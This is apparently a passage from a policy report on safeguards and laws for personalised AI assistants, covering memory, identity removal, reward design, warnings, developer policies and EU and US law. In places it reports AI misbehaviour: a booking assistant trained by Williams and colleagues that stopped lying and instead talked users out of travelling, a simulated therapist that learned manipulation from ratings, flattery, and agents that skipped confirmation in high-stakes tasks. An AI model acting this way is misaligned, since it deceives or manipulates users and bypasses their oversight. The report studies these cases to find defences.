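Developers can limit what goes into a profile, control how the profile affects answers, change what training rewards, or warn the user. Researchers have tested only some of these safeguards, and one of the most promising covers only part of the problem. Most of the safeguards also remove some of the help people want from a personalised assistant.

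### Limiting what the assistant remembers

Users of the large assistants can view and delete at least some of the assistants' memories, but this only helps if they think to look. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints, and for months the tool left it out. The omissions produced no error message, so nothing looked broken. Illingworth checked the memory file only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found.

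Deletion gets harder once memories have been copied. In March 2026 Google released a tool that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that a system, rather than the user, assembles the imported text from remarks across months of chats, and that the text records the system's interpretation of those remarks. If one assistant wrongly infers that a user is in debt, the import can carry the mistake to the next one, and correcting the original leaves the copy unchanged.

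Developers could also keep memories separate by purpose, so that those from one kind of task don't affect another. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memories of harmless earlier sessions. The models judged mathematical work, arguments and poems too kindly after users had sought emotional support, and too harshly after users had described being harmed by uncritical feedback. When users had asked to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the models also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks.

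Keeping emotional conversations out of maths sessions should prevent the first of these problems. It would help less with the coding agent, because a chore and a high-stakes task can both involve code. The agent's note itself has to be narrower. "Don't ask before renaming files in this folder" is safer than "User dislikes being asked for confirmation". But Lampinen found that models overgeneralised when using memories as well as when writing them, so careful wording may not be enough.

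Strict separation would also block useful connections. If a user mentions a child's nut allergy while asking about a hospital visit, the assistant should remember the allergy when planning meals.

Storing less doesn't necessarily make an assistant worse. Illingworth describes an Anthropic test in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. They were different models, though, so memory may not explain the gap.

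### Removing details that shouldn't matter

A developer can let the assistant keep a full profile but tell it to use personal information only where relevant. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October 2026 version adds several pages on context. Models should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. They should also use this information naturally or silently where possible, which makes replies less awkward but makes it harder for users to notice that a memory shaped the answer.

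Models don't follow such instructions reliably, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, remove irrelevant details before the model answers. Suppose someone writes, "I'm unemployed. Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" The system works as follows:

1. A specialised model finds explicit statements of identity, here "I'm unemployed".
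2. A language model judges whether removing the statement would change what the answer needs to contain. It wouldn't here, but it would if the question were about unemployment benefits.
3. Another language model deletes the irrelevant statement or replaces it with a neutral word such as "individual".
4. The main model answers the rewritten question.
5. If the developer wants some personalisation, a model then adapts the style, for example by using simpler words for a high-school student. A final check compares the two versions, and the system sends the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

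The researchers tested the first four steps on three open models with 18 identities, such as "Hindu", "teenager" and "PhD". For each test, they measured how far each identity's score was from the average for all identities. If three identities scored 80, 82 and 84, for example, the average distance would be 1.3 points. The table shows this distance averaged over the three models.

| Test | No safeguard | Instruction to ignore identity | Identity removed |
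| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Difficult general knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Removing the identity reduced the differences by 57% to 89%, depending on the test. Instructing the models to ignore identity worked much less consistently, and it increased the differences on harmful requests. But most of the differences were small to begin with. The 89% reduction comes largely from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose average distance on general knowledge fell from 4.5 points to 0.25. For the other two models it fell from about 0.44 to 0.18.

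Rewriting the questions didn't make the answers worse. With Llama 3.3, scores on all four tests were within 0.3 points of those for questions that never mentioned an identity. The researchers checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them. In one of the mistakes, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The method's main limitation is that it only detects identities that users state outright. Zhang and colleagues leave writing style, earlier conversations and expressed preferences to future research. The method therefore wouldn't help Amina, whose name suggested her ethnicity, or someone who gets worse answers because of their dialect. A developer could translate every request into standard English, but this might change the meaning and would treat some people's English as a fault to correct. The researchers also didn't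 test large commercial models. Answering a request that mentions an identity is slower and more expensive, because it takes at least three language-model calls instead of one.

### Rewarding more than approval

Neither of these safeguards would stop a model from flattering its user if training rewards flattery. In the invented example about the minimum wage, 80% of users liked an answer slanted towards their politics and 60% liked the fair one. During training, a developer could deduct points from any answer that leaves out a main finding. A deduction of more than 20 points would make the fair answer score higher, even if the model knew every user's politics.

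The grader has to detect the omission, though, and if it catches only half of omissions, the deduction has to be more than 40 points. A model can also learn to mislead in ways the grader doesn't check. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

Another option is to ask for ratings later, when users know how the advice turned out. Daniel might be grateful for the loan that evening and regret it three months later. But late ratings are slow to collect, and a user who never hears about a cheaper loan will stay satisfied with the expensive one.

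OpenAI criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval" in a passage of the new Spec quoted by Mowshowitz. It wants its models to consider how users might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think, for example before sending an angry email. But a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Otherwise, an assistant could overrule its users based on what it predicts they would decide on reflection. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these principles and plans to share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

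### Labels and warnings

Warnings have done little to reduce influence in the experiments so far. The pop-up about microtargeting made no meaningful difference, and most readers still chose a sponsored book when it was labelled.

One likely reason is that a warning reveals a motive without showing which claim is wrong or what is missing. "This assistant earns a commission" would probably help Daniel less than "Two other lenders charge less for the same loan". An assistant could also show users the answer it would have given without their profile, which would make any slant easier to spot. Both improvements are plausible, but the experiments on warnings and labels didn't test them.

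Labels can be worthwhile even if they don't make people harder to persuade, because people need to know about a sponsor before they can complain about it or switch to another assistant. But the more often warnings appear, the more likely people are to ignore them.

### Testing a personalised assistant

Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation by measuring people's attitudes, then randomly assigning them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI versions, which differed in whether the steering was explicit. The researchers then measured attitudes and behaviour, and debriefed the participants. They assessed both efficacy (whether the AI changed people's minds) and propensity (how often it tried to manipulate them), because frequent attempts that rarely succeed need a different remedy from rare attempts that usually succeed.

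To find out what personalisation adds, researchers also need to test the same model without a profile and with someone else's. The assistant's memory system should build the user's own profile from many conversations, because a simple list of facts would miss realistic errors, such as storing a user's mistaken belief without the assistant's objection. The test should also run over many sessions, because some effects appear late, as attachment did in the four-week UK trial.

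Measuring effects on subgroups takes far more participants than measuring an average effect. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them. To include about 50 susceptible users, the developer would need 2,500 users in total. Even 1,000 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

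### What developers have promised

In the red lines of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, personalisation may override only "guidelines", the weakest level of instruction. For example, a user who wants the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate can override a guideline against swearing. Other companies that build on OpenAI's models don't have to follow the rule on personalisation, so if Daniel's lender used one of these models, the ban on manipulation would apply but not the limit on personalisation. According to Mowshowitz, the red lines are unchanged in the October 2026 version.

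The new version also addresses political slant. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found the same problem in the earlier GPT-4.1, which scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation.

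Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to influence people with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, or if that person would be upset to find out. Businesses that use Claude are not allowed to have it manipulate customers against the customers' interests, for example by creating false urgency. That would rule out what Daniel's assistant did, if Claude follows the constitution.

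Google and OpenAI also have frameworks for severe risks, but they treat persuasion differently. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version sets a threshold at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*). Google still calls this threshold exploratory. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach it. This helps keep the models away from criminals but doesn't make the released assistant less manipulative.

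The same version added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm, but none for manipulation. An assistant that pushed thousands of people into bad loans might therefore never reach Google's threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a capability assessment and independent testing for manipulation, but it evaluates safeguards against misuse only for cyberattacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

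In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which governs testing for severe harm before release. It said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. One argument for this change is that the harm from persuasion depends heavily on how people use a model. But investigations start only after the model is available, when it may already have influenced many people.

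### What users lose

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues set out the case for personalisation in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models…* (2024). Without it, a small number of developers decide how an assistant should behave for hundreds of millions of people with different values and ways of speaking. Personalisation could make assistants more useful, give more people access to them and reduce the dominance of one culture's norms. Kirk and colleagues also warn that personalisation without limits could lead to mass profiling and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and leave open who should set those limits.

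Strict limits could therefore harm some of the people they are meant to protect. An assistant that removed every mention of race would give everyone the default neighbourhood recommendations, which already suited White users. If Marta's assistant couldn't remember that her income varies, it might recommend a loan with fixed payments that she can't afford in months when she earns little.

Checking for discrimination can require collecting more personal data. A developer needs about 1,800 questions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that answers are 90% accurate for one group and 87% accurate for another, and has to know which group each user belongs to. If one group makes up 2% of users and each person asks one question, the developer has to collect group labels from about 90,000 people.

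The developer could ask users to volunteer which groups they belong to, but those who agree may differ from those who decline. It could instead guess users' groups from their names or writing, but that would bring back the errors and stereotypes it is trying to detect. Deleting the group data after each test would reduce the risk that it leaks or that someone adds it to users' profiles, but the developer would have to collect it again for the next model.

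## Which laws apply to personalised influence and unequal treatment?

The European Union bans some manipulative AI, but only if it is likely to cause significant harm. The United States has no equivalent ban and relies mainly on older laws against deception and discrimination, along with newer state laws on AI. Both sets of laws are easier to apply to a false claim or a rejected application than to a persuasive conversation or biased advice.

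### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also covers companies based elsewhere if they offer AI systems in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 5 lists the Act's bans, two of which concern influence and have applied since February 2025.

The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation and deception. It applies only if four conditions are all met:

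1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques have to make people appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

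The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these conditions, but the guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

Under the guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. For example, it can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques because they earned good ratings from people, as the simulated therapist trained by Williams and colleagues did. If the manipulation is incidental, the developer stays within the law as long as it has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

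The European Commission gives tailored messages as an example of a manipulative technique if they influence someone to the point of significant harm. But personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. Persuasion remains lawful if its aims are open, the information is accurate and relevant, and people are free to make up their own minds.

Regulators normally decide whether a technique distorts behaviour by considering its effect on an average member of the group it targets. This works badly for personalised messages, because an appeal to Daniel's fear of failing his children might have no effect on an average borrower. The guidelines therefore allow regulators to consider the effect on a specific person instead.

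The fourth condition probably excludes the most cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must always be significant.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The system doesn't have to use a deceptive technique, and regulators don't have to show that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

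According to the guidelines, being heavily in debt or temporarily unemployed can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. Daniel's distress about his divorce probably wouldn't count either. If his assistant worked in the EU, a regulator would therefore have to use the first ban and show that the loan was likely to harm him significantly.

Amina's case is different because the AI Act names ethnic minorities as an example of a vulnerable group. An accidental bias doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but it can if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such a group, can see that serious harm is likely, and fails to correct the bias. That gives companies a strong reason to fix any bias they find, but it could also discourage some from looking for it.

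### Three test cases

The table applies the two bans to a flattering assistant, a secretly sponsored recommendation and a scam. No court appears to have ruled on cases like these, so the answers are only an interpretation of the legal text and guidelines.

| Case | Manipulation or exploitation? | Distorted behaviour? | Significant harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An assistant tells a user they were right in a quarrel | Possibly | Possibly | Rarely |
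| A shopping assistant secretly promotes sponsored novels | Probably | Probably | No |
| The same assistant secretly promotes expensive loans | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| A scam exploits an older person's failing memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the losses are large |

Flattery can make people less willing to apologise, but a damaged friendship is unlikely to count as significant harm unless the consequences are severe. The closest example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and have a heart attack, and the developer has taken no precautions, the system is illegal even if nobody intended the harm. A companion app can legally be appealing and keep users engaged, but it may be illegal if it makes them dependent to the point of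 suicidal behaviour.

The promotion of sponsored novels in the ebook experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro fails only the last condition. The experiment is good evidence that hidden promotion influences people, but buying a mediocre novel does not cause them significant harm.

Consumer law is more useful here than the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. A trader can break it even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading. A shop that hides a paid promotion could therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act.

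The scam is the clearest case because the guidelines give almost the same example. The AI Act may do little to deter a criminal who is already committing fraud. The ban matters more for the companies whose models criminals use, because the European Commission expects them to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Simulated phishing in security training, like the university emails described earlier, is outside the ban because it doesn't cause significant harm.

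### Who enforces the AI Act, and what has been delayed

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on banned practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, made the AI Office the only enforcer for most assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office is also responsible for AI built into very large platforms. National authorities generally supervise other assistants, such as one that a lender builds on another company's model.

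The same amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These two bans took effect on 2 December 2026 but have little to do with personalisation.

The amendments also delayed the rules most relevant to unequal treatment. The AI Act classes software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Developers of such software will have to check their data for bias and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These rules were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them.

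The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards on how developers should comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

Developers did gain clearer permission to test for bias. They can now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so even if their system isn't high-risk, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They also have to restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The change removes one legal obstacle to the counterfactual tests and group comparisons described earlier, but it doesn't require anyone to run them.

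### What other EU laws add

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. An AI account that posed as an ordinary forum user, as in the Reddit experiment, would normally break this rule. But an assistant can comply by saying that it is AI, without mentioning that it remembers last month's conversations or that a sponsor paid for its recommendation.

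The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), regulates profiling, which means automatically assessing or predicting things such as someone's interests, health or finances from their personal data. It gives people the right to see and correct their data and to stop its use for direct marketing. Companies need a specific justification, such as explicit consent, to use sensitive data about health, ethnicity, religion, politics or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sensitive data includes information that reveals such a trait indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

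The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the court ruled that the restriction can cover a credit agency's score if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule might have helped Amina if her assistant had decided her application, but it probably wouldn't cover a suggestion about which lender to try.

Amina's best claim would be under the EU's equality laws, which ban racial discrimination in access to goods and services and can cover proxies such as names. Equality bodies can ask the regulator for documents about an AI system, but Amina would first have to suspect that her neighbour got a better answer.

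The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, and from showing profile-based ads to users they know are children. It also bans them from designing their pages to trick people into choices. These rules might not cover an ad inside a standalone chatbot, because the Act regulates platforms and search engines. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's bans also cover chatbots from other kinds of company.

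The EU has had stricter rules for political ads since October 2025. Advertisers can target people online only with data collected from those people, and only with their explicit consent. They can't use profiles based on sensitive data, and they have to disclose how they targeted the ad. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. The rules would apply to a party that paid for tailored messages, but probably not to an assistant that slanted its answers because users rewarded it for agreeing with them.

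### Deception and discrimination law in the United States

US federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that use AI. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Hiding a sponsor could easily meet this test. Daniel's assistant is a harder case, because it can shame him into borrowing without saying anything false.

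The FTC could instead argue that the practice is unfair. It would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. Unlike the AI Act's bans, this test can cover a small harm to many people.

Civil rights laws ban discrimination in employment, housing and credit, whether or not a company uses AI. Some also cover steps before the final decision. For example, estate agents may not steer buyers towards neighbourhoods because of their race, and the rules on credit discrimination can cover businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders. The neighbourhood recommendations that Kantharuban and colleagues tested and the referral Amina received resemble this conduct, but whether these laws apply to a general-purpose chatbot is unsettled.

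Companies can also face claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which matters when bias comes from dialect or other proxies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue their employers over these practices.

### State laws and attempts to override them

Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Shoppers learn from this notice that a price is personalised but not whether other people pay less, which they would need to know to look for a better deal.

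Some states regulate particular kinds of chatbot. California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah's law on mental health chatbots deals more directly with personalised influence. It bans companies from choosing which products to advertise to a person, or how to present the ads, based on what that person tells the chatbot. Daniel's assistant would break a rule like that, but Utah's law doesn't cover it because it is a lending assistant.

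Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 and kept negotiating a narrower replacement. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to companies' current duties.

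Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that have them. The order criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can make states more cautious about passing or enforcing one.

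### What regulators have enforced

No regulator appears to have publicly punished a company for personalised influence under either of the AI Act's bans. The nearest European cases concern other problems. Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind Replika, an AI companion, €5 million in 2025 for using people's data without a valid legal basis and not checking users' ages. In January 2026 the EU began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot, after Grok produced sexual deepfakes (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)).

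Discrimination law has produced more results, mainly in the US. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the government's complaint, one applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates, a simple version of the counterfactual test, and got an interview only when she appeared younger.

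The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta is closer to personalisation. The department alleged that Facebook's system for choosing who saw housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other traits. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and agreed to change the system for all housing ads on the platform in the US, so that the people who saw each ad better matched the audience eligible to see it.

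### What the laws miss

These cases involved measurable outcomes, such as who got an interview or saw an ad. Influence in a private conversation is harder to prove. In the ebook experiment, 61% of people using the openly persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book, against 22% of those using the search page. The chatbot therefore accounted for roughly 39 of every 61 sponsored choices, but nobody could say which ones. A regulator can work with such averages, because the AI Act requires only that the harm be reasonably likely. Daniel would find it much harder to prove in court that he wouldn't have borrowed the money anyway.

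A regulator would also need evidence that only the company has. The AI Office can order companies to preserve data and give it access to their systems, so it could run the same conversations with and without a user's profile. It has had these powers only since the summer of 2026.

If an assistant infers a trait and stores it in a user's profile, such as "probably Muslim", the user can ask to see and delete it. But a name or dialect can also affect a model's answers without any inference being stored, and a request for personal data would then reveal nothing wrong. Equality law can still apply because it covers how people are treated, but someone has to compare the answers that different groups receive to detect unequal treatment.

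Small harms can also add up to a large one. If a hidden sponsor costs a million users £5 each, they lose £5 million in total, but no single user suffers what the AI Act would count as significant harm. Consumer law can cover this. Consumer groups in the EU can sue on behalf of many people, but they first have to notice a loss that is too small for most victims to investigate.

The largest legal gap on unequal treatment may be advice. An employer that offers women less than equally qualified men is likely to break the law. That law may not cover an assistant that advises women to ask for less, as models did in tests by Born and colleagues, because the assistant doesn't employ them or decide their pay. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably won't cover it either, even after they start to apply in December 2027, because those rules cover tools that employers use to choose or manage workers. An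 employer who agrees to each applicant's salary request could then pay women less without using AI.
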